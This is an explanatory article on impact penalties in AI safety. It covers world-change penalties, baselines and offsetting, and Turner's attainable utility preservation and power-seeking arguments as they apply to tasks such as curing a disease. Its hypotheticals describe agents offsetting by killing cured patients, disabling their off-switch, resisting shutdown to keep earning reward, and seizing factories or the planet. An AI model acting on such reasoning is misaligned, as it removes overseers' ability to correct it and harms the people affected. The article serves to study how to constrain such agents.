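# Penalizing an AI agent's power gain instead of its changes to the world, and what that means for ambitious tasks

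## What are impact penalties, attainable utility and power?

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward, based on how large an effect they judge its action to have. AI safety researchers proposed them because a reward that describes only the task gives the agent no reason to avoid side effects. The proposals differ mainly in what they count as an effect. Early ones measure how much the agent has changed the state of the world. A later family, which Alexander Turner began to develop as a graduate student at Oregon State University, measures how much the agent has changed its own ability to achieve goals, which is roughly its power. The two approaches often give similar results for small chores but different results for ambitious tasks, where the purpose is to make a large change in the world.

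In the standard example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door of a room and 0 for anything else, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Walking around the vase takes two extra steps, and breaking it doesn't change the reward, so the robot goes straight through it. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not require and that people may not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a version in which the robot has to move a box across the room.

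Subtracting reward for breaking the vase protects only the vase. The robot could still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalize every possible disruption. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why such a list of penalties is so much harder to write than the task. The designer has already thought about the task, but the list would have to cover everything that ought to stay as it is. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change that nobody asked for is more likely to be bad than good. A general penalty on large effects can therefore serve as a crude substitute for the list. The same penalty might also work for other robots, since knocking over furniture is a bad idea in almost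 any job. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test environments, likewise aims for a general heuristic against side effects instead of explicit constraints.

Language-model agents doing office work have a version of the same problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, such as cancelling a whole series of meetings when asked to cancel only one. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and a check on the goal alone would have missed these violations. Many of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where any change before a clarifying question counted as a violation. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorized change. The test measures whether changes were permitted,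 not how much harm they caused. The researchers also had to list the permitted changes for every task, which is feasible for a benchmark, but a general penalty is supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

### States, rewards and values

Impact penalties come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. A *state* is the situation at one moment, for example where a robot is and whether a vase is broken. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as stepping left. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for taking that action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "go around anything fragile, otherwise head for the door".

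The agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over time, and later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 favours quick solutions and keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. If the robot's route through the vase takes 15 steps and the route around it takes 17, breaking the vase gains the robot a little under 0.02, so a reward-maximizing robot will break it.

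The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the same total if the agent first takes action a in state s. Both depend on what the agent does afterwards, and from here on we assume it acts as well as possible.

For example, a robot might be in a row of three squares with a door just beyond the right-hand square. Stepping through the door gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. V is 1 at the right-hand square, because the robot can get the reward immediately. The reward comes one step later from the middle square, so V is 0.9 there, and V is 0.81 at the left-hand square. If the robot is on the middle square, its action value for stepping right is 0.9. The action value for standing still is 0.81, because the robot will be in the same place one step later, and for stepping left it is 0.73. Stepping right therefore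 gains the robot 0.09 over doing nothing. Turner's penalties are based on comparisons like this between an action and doing nothing.

### The general form of an impact penalty

Lindner and colleagues give a formula that covers most of the proposals:

**adjusted reward = task reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)**

Here d measures the distance between two states, and λ is the weight given to that distance. The designer has to choose the baseline, the distance measure and the weight, and each choice can go wrong separately.

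**The baseline** is what the agent's result is compared with. The state at the start of the task is a poor baseline because the world changes even without the agent. Clock hands turn and people walk about, and an agent that loses reward for every departure from the starting state has a reason to stop them. Most proposals use an inaction baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing. This penalizes the agent only for differences it makes itself. Another reason, which Turner gave in an interview on the podcast AXRP, is that in many settings people can still correct an idle agent or give it a different goal.

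Doing nothing can be harmful, however. A robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box drops it, and a self-driving car that stops steering on a highway probably crashes. Lindner and colleagues consider designing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an open problem.

**The measure of deviation**, d, determines which differences count and by how much. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Several reactions make the product. If the one with the least waste produces mostly toxic waste, the penalty favours it over a reaction that produces more waste but is harmless. No value of λ fixes this, because d measures the wrong thing. A high λ shuts the plant down, and a lower one allows the toxic waste. World-change penalties are the impact penalties in which d tracks the state of the world or the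 set of states that remain reachable.

**The weight**, λ, sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward. Suppose that d is 1 for a broken vase and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.01, the robot still breaks the vase because the shortcut gains more reward than the penalty takes away. With λ at 0.05, it walks around. If d also counts the opened door as a change of size 1, any λ above 1 makes the penalty larger than the reward for the errand, and the robot stays where it is. The useful settings in this example run from about 0.02 to 1, which is a wide range, but Lindner and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that the range can be very small. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps may then go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage.

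*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) loosely interprets λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong. A designer who trusted the reward completely would set λ to zero.

### Attainable utility and power

V(s) measures how well the agent can do at its assigned task. A designer can compute the same quantity for another goal, such as watering the plants, blocking the doorway, or putting flowers in the vase, by replacing the task's reward with that goal's. The result is the goal's *attainable utility*, which measures how well the robot could achieve the goal from its current state. A goal used only for this measurement, which the agent is not asked to pursue, is an *auxiliary goal*.

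Attainable utilities change all the time, often for goals that seem unrelated to what one is doing. In an example from Turner and colleagues, someone who goes hiking can no longer reach the airport as quickly, even if they had no plan to fly. Breaking a vase lowers the attainable utility of every goal that involves the vase, and breaking an expensive factory machine lowers it for every goal that involves making a product the machine could have made.

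Power is the broad version of this idea. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is a form of power because it helps with so many of them, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals have moved out of reach. In numbers, power is roughly the agent's average attainable utility across many goals. The exact definition makes two corrections:

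**Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]**

R(s) is the reward that a goal assigns to the agent's current state. The definition subtracts it because the agent can no longer control whether it is in that state. The factor in front converts a total over the whole future into something like an average per step. Without that factor, power would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

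A two-room example shows how these quantities differ from reward. A robot is in the left room, and a door leads to the right room. Its task gives a reward of 1 for every step in the left room, and it has collected 5 so far. An auxiliary goal would give a reward of 1 for every step in the right room. The example sets γ to 0.9 and compares the robot's situation when the door is open with its situation after someone has locked the door permanently.

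| | Door open | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| Reward already collected | 5 | 5 |
| Attainable utility of "be in the left room" | 10 | 10 |
| Attainable utility of "be in the right room" | 9 | 0 |
| Power, averaged over these two goals | 1 | 0.5 |

The lock halves the robot's power but doesn't change the reward the robot has already collected. It also doesn't hurt the robot's prospects at its own task, because the robot was going to stay in the left room anyway. A second robot that had just arrived and collected nothing would have exactly the same power as the first.

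The average above covers only two goals. Turner and colleagues also work out the case in which each goal gives every state a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot stuck in one room then has a power of 1/2, the expected value of a single random draw. A robot free to choose between two rooms has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. The gap is smaller than in the table, but the robot with a choice of rooms still has more power.

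Power in this sense depends on which goals go into the average, and someone has to choose them. If every goal rewards sitting in the left room, for example, the robot behind the locked door is exactly as powerful as the free one.

Information theory offers a way to measure an agent's control over the world directly, without defining power through goals. This measure, *empowerment*, counts in bits how precisely an agent's actions determine what happens next. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing it but noted that it doesn't account for the size of the effects. If an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses, the button gives it one bit of empowerment, the same as if it controlled a desk lamp. A measure based on goals can distinguish the two buttons, provided that some of the goals concern the houses.

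### A task that has to change the world

In all these examples, a good agent leaves the room much as it found it. But if an agent's task is to cure a disease and it succeeds, millions of people live who would have died under the inaction baseline, and they go on to work, move house and raise children. Hardly any of this is a side effect in the sense above, because the purpose of the task was to save these people. A penalty on change in the world still counts all of it, so a λ high enough to protect the vases could rule out the cure.

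The penalty could also distort what the agent does after it succeeds. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described the extreme case to Turner, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed. This would keep the penalty low by keeping the world close to the baseline.

An agent's power is separate from how much it changes the world. In the locked door example, turning one key changed almost nothing in the building but halved what the robot could do. A cure might do the reverse, changing the world enormously while leaving the agent about as capable as before. What should the penalty measure, then?

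## Why penalize power instead of change in the world?

One early proposal was to measure an AI's effect on almost everything. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) considered a very powerful AI with a simple goal such as "cure this person's cancer". Killing the patient and destroying all her cells would technically achieve it. They wanted the AI to pursue its goal only as far as it could without changing the world in any important way, and they didn't try to list everything it must avoid.

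### Low impact, with exceptions

Their AI maximizes u − μR, where u is the score for the task, R is the size of the AI's impact, and μ is a weight that plays the same role as λ. To calculate R, the designers choose millions or billions of unrelated variables that describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is if it is switched on and if it stays off. R is the largest gap between the two probabilities for any combination. No single variable matters much, but an AI that took over the world would almost certainly disturb some of them.

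Working with probabilities also keeps the penalty low when an AI has a large effect by accident. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. It serves apricots instead of biscuits, and as a result the voter chooses the other candidate. Nobody could have predicted this from the menu, so the probabilities hardly change and R stays low.

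A cure has effects that are both large and easy to predict. If everyone expects the AI to cure a common disease, then switching it on shifts the likely values of death rates, hospital budgets and probably the Shanghai stock exchange too. R is high, and lowering μ until the cure becomes worthwhile also weakens the penalty on everything else the AI might do. Armstrong and Levinstein think the problem arises even with small tasks, because news that the AI has done anything at all might spread and influence economic policy or the development of AI. There may then be no value of μ at which the AI does something useful and still has a low impact.

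Designers can't list every harm in advance, but they usually have a much clearer idea of the benefit they want, so they deliberately exempt that benefit from the penalty.

The simplest exception to the penalty covers the AI's output. Suppose the AI sends doctors a drug formula. The calculation compares the world in which the AI wrote that message with one in which a random generator produced the same message. The formula's effects are the same in both worlds, so they don't add to the penalty. If the AI also copied itself onto other computers, that would still count. The weakness is that nothing checks the message, so a formula for a poison would also be exempt.

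Another exception takes success as given. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random pick replaces its advice. After a year the owners announce whether the stock beat all the others. R compares only worlds in which they announced that it did, so their new wealth is present whether the AI was on or off, and it cancels out. This could also work for an AI that picks one drug candidate out of a thousand. But it requires a reasonable chance that people would have succeeded by luck, so it suits a choice from a list better than a discovery that nobody would have stumbled on.

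One arrangement uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate and assesses its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses, so supplying a correct coordinate has almost no impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits. The arrangement fails if the AIs can detect each other, so it wouldn't suit two robots working in a hospital.

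All of these allow some useful work, but the designers have to create a new exemption for each kind of benefit and then trust whatever it permits.

### Counting lost options

A world-change penalty can also measure what the agent could still bring about, instead of how things stand. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed the best-known version:

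**penalty = the average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the actual state, 0)**

The reachability of a state is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. It can be lower the more steps the agent needs to get there, but the examples below ignore distance. The "max" means only losses of reachability count. An older approach checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. Under that rule, breaking one vase and breaking a hundred both incur the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to avoid breaking more.

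A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. From the baseline, where both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, and the penalty is 0.75.

The same arithmetic gives odd results for medicine. Suppose a patient would have died under the baseline and the agent saves her. From the baseline, the agent could have reached only states in which she is dead. Now it can reach those states and also states in which she is alive, so it has lost nothing and the penalty is 0. But if the agent wipes out the pathogen, it loses every state that contains the pathogen. That is half of all states, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for breaking a vase. The formula doesn't account for people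 wanting the pathogen gone. Krakovna and colleagues note that a designer could count gains as well as losses, but then the penalty for saving the patient would also be 0.5.

Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to justify necessary side effects. A large enough reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs it requires, while the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase. A large reward for curing a disease could work the same way, but it would weaken the protection of everything else. If the cure is worth 1,000 and the penalty for breaking a vase is 0.5, the agent will break the vase to raise its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, because that adds 1 to its expected reward.

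### Three baselines

Every penalty of this kind also depends on what the agent's result is compared with. Krakovna and her colleagues test the options on small examples. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent should leave it alone. In another, a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt and should not put it back. The last example comes from a later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase inside the house unless the agent closes the door behind it.

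| Baseline | What the agent's result is compared with | Leaves the sushi alone? | Leaves the rescued vase safe? | Closes the door? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the task began | No | Yes | Yes |
| Initial inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing since the task began | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action | Yes | Yes | No |

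The **starting-state baseline** penalizes the agent even for changes it didn't cause, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the diner gets it. An agent that worked on a disease for ten years under this baseline would have reasons to interfere with other people throughout that time.

The **initial-inaction baseline** removes that problem, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But the vase on the other belt would have broken, so this baseline penalizes the agent for keeping it whole. Suppose the agent gets a one-off reward of 1 for saving the vase, and then a penalty of 0.02 for every step in which the vase is whole when it would otherwise be broken. With 20 steps to go, the penalties for leaving the vase safe add up to 0.4, so the agent ends up with 0.6. If it puts the vase straight back on the belt, so that it breaks only two steps late, the agent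 ends up with 0.96. An agent is offsetting when it undoes the effects of its own action, including the wanted ones, to reduce the penalty. Filan's agent, which cures cancer and then kills as many people as the disease would have, is offsetting too.

The **stepwise-inaction baseline** is reset at every step to what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent is penalized for taking the vase off the belt when it does so. At the next step, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so putting it back would be a new change and would add another penalty. Similarly, once the patients have recovered, the baseline includes their being alive, so killing them no longer lowers the penalty.

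The drawback is that the agent also stops cleaning up after itself. In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline also misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a high-rise, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. Designers can fix this with *inaction rollouts*, which predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for a while, and compare that with doing nothing from the start. The agent then receives the penalty for breaking the vase when it lets go.

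Rollouts don't solve the problem of the open door. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, so the agent receives a penalty whether or not it later closes the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. On AXRP, Turner pointed out that closing the door could make things worse for the agent. Closing it changes what the agent can achieve compared with leaving it open, so the agent may receive a second penalty even though the vase never broke.

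*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) describes a more serious case. An agent driving a car accelerates towards its destination, and the car will keep rolling if the agent does nothing. The light ahead is red and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent was already penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so it has no further reason to brake. A medical version might be a drug that damages the liver after a year unless someone adjusts the dose. The agent would be penalized for the damage when it released the drug, and would gain nothing by adjusting the dose later.

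### Which consequences did people want?

Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both undo something the agent did. Krakovna and colleagues argue in the 2020 paper that the difference lies in the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the store, so it should undo what it can. It took the vase off the belt because somebody wanted the vase to survive. A good penalty would have to distinguish between them, but the stepwise baseline prevents both.

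They suggest returning to the initial-inaction baseline, which allows offsetting, and using the task reward to prevent the bad kind. The designer rewards the agent for every step in which the task remains done, instead of once at the end. In the earlier example, a reward of 0.05 per step for a whole vase would outweigh the penalty of 0.02, so the agent would leave the vase where it was. If the task were to cure a disease, the agent would collect reward for as long as the patients stayed alive.

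Lindner and colleagues find three problems with rewarding the agent for the finished state of a task. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harm that comes with the completed task. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an agent that keeps earning reward after the job is done has a reason to avoid being switched off, which seems especially awkward for a safety measure. As a fallback for designers who can't write such a reward, Krakovna suggests in a post that the inaction baseline restart each time the agent earns reward. After the cure, the agent's actions would be compared with a world in which the cure already exists.

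Other proposals try to sort the consequences directly. In one, the agent should undo the effects of its means, such as the open door, but leave alone whatever follows from the goal itself. Lindner and colleagues sketch how this might work with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would have to leave alone everything the graph shows to be a result of the goal, and could offset the rest. This works only if the task has a definite goal state and someone has the graph.

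It also assumes that people welcome everything that follows from the goal. Suppose a treatment saves patients who then remain carriers and infect others. These infections follow from the patients' survival, so the agent would have to let them happen, even though people would want it to intervene.

The alternative is to separate people from mere mechanism, an idea Filan raised on AXRP. Under this rule, an agent should leave alone what people do in response to its work but may counteract what the wind does. Doctors who use a new drug are making choices, so the agent shouldn't undo the results. An infection that spreads from the survivors is mechanism, so the agent may counteract it, and the rule therefore handles the carriers better. But the agent needs a reliable way to tell which parts of the world are people whose choices it should respect, and most real events mix people and mechanism.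 For example, a patient who skips half his pills helps to breed resistant bacteria.

Turner doubted that either distinction would solve the problem in general. He could imagine versions good enough for practical use, but he expected both to become messy and leave edge cases that an agent could exploit. He also said that he understood the door example but didn't really understand what was going wrong in it.

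### Impact as a change in what agents can achieve

Turner's alternative begins with a different account of impact, in which people call an event a big deal when it changes how well they can get what they want. In the discussion of his post *Attainable Utility Theory*, he describes impact as something only agents experience, such as losing access to utility.

His examples distinguish this from physical change. Rearranging a group of stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it wouldn't matter to anyone. Losing your keys moves only a few grams of metal, but it can ruin your day. He also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus, first with no idea what anything is made of and then in their usual state of mind. He predicts that the bonus will feel equally important both times, which would mean the feeling doesn't come from tracking changes in atoms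 or objects.

Armstrong and Levinstein had come close to this. One of their other suggestions was to take a large set of goals and check that knowing whether the AI was on made little difference to how well the world would score on any of them. This method measures how the world turns out, while Turner's attainable utilities describe what an agent could achieve if it tried. He mostly measures them for the AI itself.

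The penalty is meant to protect people, but it measures what the agent can do. This is partly because a designer knows which actions a robot can take, while nobody has a good list of the actions open to a person. What the robot can do also overlaps somewhat with what people can do. If the robot breaks a vase, neither the robot nor its owner can put flowers in it. And people could get the robot to do for them whatever it remains able to do, as long as they can still correct it.

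Penalizing power and preventing side effects overlap only partly. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner distinguishes two uses of impact measures: stopping very capable agents from seizing power, and preventing ordinary side effects, such as a car running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He thinks preventing ordinary side effects is hopeless with a superhuman agent unless designers first deal with power. He also concedes that a penalty on the agent's own abilities would miss some side effects, such as a broken vase on the other side of the planet, and that others depend on what people value.

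Turner also argues that an agent could find gaps in a penalty based on changes to the world. The billions of variables are meant to work like tripwires, so that an agent can't do anything terrible without touching one. But the agent is still searching for the highest score it can get without touching them, and people may have no way of knowing whether a gap is left. Penalizing the gain in power targets the takeover itself, which might require little physical change at first, perhaps a few altered passwords.

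### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's reason for focusing on power is a conjecture he published as TurnTrout (2020) in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*. It holds that the best policies for an unaligned goal tend to cause a catastrophe, and that they do so because the goal gives the agent reasons to seek power. An unaligned goal here is one whose best policies don't all do what people want, and a catastrophe is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. An asteroid strike is a clear case, because it would ruin the prospects of almost any goal, human or machine.

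The conjecture rests on two claims. The first is that as long as people keep control over the future, their long-term prospects remain reasonably good. Human values are complicated, and an AI that pursued a slightly wrong version of them might produce a terrible future. But people who still have time, energy and resources can recover from most things that go wrong. If this is right, a penalty only has to leave people with the means to pursue their values, without having to describe what those values are.

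The second claim is that an agent would normally take control from people only to achieve its own goal better. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would do so because people use materials it needs and might switch it off. A machine built to make staples would face the same obstacles, and would also come into conflict with the paperclip machine. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources, so very different goals lead to the same struggle, which is the "convergence" in the name.

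Turner's conjecture concerns what tends to make catastrophe the *best* policy for an agent in a world as complicated as ours, so it allows for exceptions. An agent that values harm for its own sake would cause catastrophe even without any interest in power. A badly run power grid might set off a nuclear war by accident. Some unaligned goals are harmless, such as one best achieved by doing nothing. Turner also leaves out the dangers of many people deploying such agents at once.

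Turner bases a safety method on the contrapositive of the conjecture. Suppose that whenever an agent's best policy is catastrophic, the reason is that it seeks power. Then if the agent has no reason to seek power, its best policy isn't catastrophic. This inference is valid for the "whenever" version of the conjecture.

Turner's published wording is weaker. One reader compared it to the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die because they have no oxygen. That claim is true, but it doesn't follow that people teleported there with oxygen would tend to live. Removing the usual cause of a disaster helps only if nothing else would cause it anyway. Turner replied that he means the strong version, which says that if the best policy for a goal that isn't evil is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. A power penalty depends on that strong version, which may or may not be true.

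A trained system may also behave differently from the best policy for its reward. Turner later added a note to these posts saying that they treat a reward as if it specified the agent's goal, which he now considers a serious misconception about how training works. An agent trained with a power penalty would not automatically want to avoid power. The conjecture can support the choice of what to penalize, but it can't guarantee that training will instil an aversion to it.

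### Do the task, but do not gain power

The resulting rule is to do the task but not gain power. Turner calls this approach *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). In its conceptual form, the penalty depends on how much the agent's actions change its power, in the everyday sense of the word. His example tasks are modest: making paperclips, putting a strawberry on a plate, and painting a car pink.

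For an agent that runs a paperclip factory, the rule should prevent it from building lots of new factories or copying itself, since both would greatly increase what it could do. The rule shouldn't lead the agent to do nothing, because doing nothing would earn no reward. Turner hopes for a narrow improvement in efficiency, in which the agent reads a beginner's book on paperclips and makes a few more of them.

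The rule weighs reward against a penalty for gaining power, rather than setting a hard limit. Suppose the agent could make ten paperclips a day, make ten a day and also take control of the planet, or take control and make millions. The second plan always loses to the first, because taking control adds a penalty and no reward. In this sense, the agent avoids *unnecessary* power.

The plan with millions of clips is harder to rule out. Suppose that making ten clips a day gains the agent 1 unit of power, while taking over gains 1,000 units and yields 5 million clips a day. If every clip is worth 1, the modest plan beats doing nothing only when λ is below 10, while the takeover beats doing nothing whenever λ is below 5,000. The agent takes over at any λ below 5,000, even when λ is below 10, because the millions of clips far outweigh the penalty there. Above 5,000 it does nothing, so no value of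 λ makes it choose the ten clips.

The problem disappears if the reward has a ceiling. If ten clips a day earn the maximum reward, the takeover adds nothing, and the agent chooses the modest plan at any λ between 0 and 10. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise wanted their AI's task score to be bounded, with a level near the maximum that isn't too difficult to reach, so that the AI wouldn't accept a huge penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. Turner assumes that designers will start with a strict penalty and relax it until they get reasonable plans, and that this will happen before the agent finds a takeover worthwhile. In this example, the second assumption depends on the ceiling.

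Penalizing power instead of change in the world makes several problems less pressing. The agent doesn't need billions of variables or the right way to divide the world into objects, because it only has to predict its own abilities. Changes to unreachable stars don't count, because they wouldn't help or hinder the agent. The distant consequences of an apricot at breakfast don't count either, unless the agent can foresee that they would make it more powerful.

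### A cure handed to doctors

Turner's paperclip agent changes very little. One can infer from his concept that the same rule would allow a cure for a disease, but that inference takes some steps that his examples don't need.

Imagine an agent that works out the formula for a drug, sends it to a group of doctors and stops. The doctors test the drug, factories produce it, and millions of people survive who would have died. Nearly every variable that Armstrong and Levinstein might have chosen now has a different value. But the agent has no more money, machines or authority than it had at the start. If someone gave it another goal, such as making paperclips or painting cars, it would perform about as well as before. Its power has barely changed, so its penalty is small despite the enormous benefit.

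The agent could also cure the same disease by taking over the laboratories, buying the factories and keeping the formula secret, so that every hospital depends on it. A penalty on changes to the world would give the two plans similar scores, because most of the change comes from the patients who live, and they recover under both plans. A penalty on power would penalize the second plan much more, without anyone having to specify that patients matter or that monopolies are dangerous.

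Penalizing only power also removes the agent's reason to kill the survivors. Under the initial-inaction baseline, their deaths would lower the penalty by bringing the world closer to the one without a cure. Killing them wouldn't lower a penalty on power, because their survival never raised it much. The designers don't have to decide which consequences of the cure were part of the task.

Turner is more cautious about which tasks suit an agent under a power penalty. He expects such agents to be uncompetitive at many tasks, but thinks they could do well at putting apples on plates, construction and perhaps answering questions. A drug formula is arguably the answer to a question, which would put this version of the cure on his list. He rules out having a single agent make the whole future safe, because that would take a great deal of power and the penalty restricts a well-meaning agent as much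 as a dangerous one. By the time of the AXRP interview, he had also become less hopeful about the more ambitious uses. If designers could simply raise the amount of impact they allowed, he expected competition to push some of them to raise it too far.

The inference also assumes that the agent can find the formula without gaining much power on the way. One reader asked Turner whether an AI that has to invent a better solar cell would already break the rule by reading a textbook on materials science, since that knowledge would help with many other goals. Turner replied that it depends on how much power the textbook provides compared with other plans. An agent working on a disease may also need laboratories, patient records and years of computing time, which might all give it more power than a textbook would. Whether a penalty would still let it finish depends on exactly how the penalty measures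 those gains.

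## How is the power penalty calculated, and does it let a cure through?

Turner and colleagues wrote the AUP formula before Turner published his conjecture about power and catastrophe. They wanted an agent that people could still correct after giving it the wrong reward, so the formula also discourages some changes that have little to do with gaining power. In the 2020 version of *Conservative Agency*, the agent's adjusted reward for taking action a in state s is:

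**R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)**

**Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|**

**Scale(s) = the sum, over all auxiliary goals i, of Qᵢ(s, ∅)**

R(s, a) is the reward for the task, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i, meaning how well the agent would do at that goal if it took action a and then pursued the goal as well as it could. The vertical bars turn negative differences into positive ones, so losing an ability adds as much to the penalty as gaining one.

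In the two-room example, the robot is in the left room with the door open, and γ is 0.9. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step in the left room, and the other does the same for the right room. The left-room goal is worth 10 whether or not the robot locks the door permanently. The right-room goal is worth 8.1 if the robot does nothing for one step, because it can still move to the right room, and 0 if it locks the door. The penalty is therefore 8.1 and the scale is 18.1, so locking the door lowers the adjusted reward by about 0.45 × λ. If the door were already locked and the robot had only this one chance to unlock it, the penalty for unlocking it would also be 8.1, this time for gaining access to the right room.

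The penalty is divided by a scale because the units of an auxiliary goal are arbitrary. If a designer multiplied all the auxiliary rewards by 100, the goals would be the same, but the penalty would be 100 times larger without this division. Adding the same bonus to every state also leaves the goals unchanged, but it raises the scale and so weakens the penalty. Turner and colleagues avoid this with an alternative that divides by the penalty for some mild action instead. The units of the task reward matter too, so a designer who doubles that reward has to double λ to get the same behaviour.

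The assumption that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and people will switch it off unless it disables the off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch now ought to incur a huge penalty, because with γ at 0.996, the difference between staying on forever and being off is 250. But if the agent does nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so the two attainable utilities differ by only 1. Inaction rollouts fix this by having the agent do nothing for long enough that the shutdown happens in the comparison.

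### Why random goals can stand in for power

Power is roughly an average of attainable utilities over many goals, so the penalty can track power even though the formula has no term for it. If designers draw the auxiliary goals at random, they sample the utilities in that average, and an action that makes the agent much more powerful will probably change the sampled utilities.

This works only if abilities for different goals tend to rise and fall together. In the 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner gave two everyday reasons to expect that. An agent that dies can't achieve any of its goals, and an agent that becomes faster will probably be better at most of them. He said he had no formal explanation when he wrote the first paper, and that he wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* partly to find one.

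The method needs few random goals, which is some evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are related. If they were unrelated, designers would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't break things". Turner and colleagues needed only five in small gridworlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, used a single random goal in much larger worlds.

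Tarsney (2025) examines the same assumption more generally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim may have limited predictive value. This limitation probably matters least for a penalty in extreme cases, because almost every goal becomes harder if the agent is destroyed and easier if it takes over a country. A smaller gain, such as access to one laboratory, might help with a few goals and do nothing for the rest, so a penalty calculated from a handful of random goals could miss it.

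Designers can also choose an auxiliary goal that tracks power more directly. Turner has suggested "stay switched on", which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is active. Money, computers and control over people would all help an agent stay on, so gaining any of them should raise the attainable utility of this goal.

### No free attainable utility

In 2018 Turner proved a theorem, which he called "no free attainable utility", that seems to rule out gaps between the auxiliary goals. If an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. The argument is that an action can help the agent only by making some rewarding observation more likely, which makes any other goal that rewards the same observation easier too.

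An agent therefore can't get better at its task without incurring some penalty if the penalty covers every goal a computer program could define. In theory, Turner's 2018 version of AUP covered them all.

The theorem guarantees less than its name suggests, because the other goal can be almost a copy of the first. An agent that becomes better at making paperclips for a reward of 1 each also becomes better at making them for half that reward, which is enough to satisfy the theorem. The 2018 version also gave each goal a weight that halved with every extra bit in the program describing it, so a change that affected only complicated goals would add very little to the penalty. No computer can run through all possible goals. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 in their gridworld tests, and the theorem doesn't ensure that any particular 30 include one that the action affects.

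It also doesn't show how large the penalty will be. A small improvement to a paperclip machine and a takeover of the planet both get a penalty above zero, but an impact penalty is useful only if it is much larger for the takeover.

### Gains and losses

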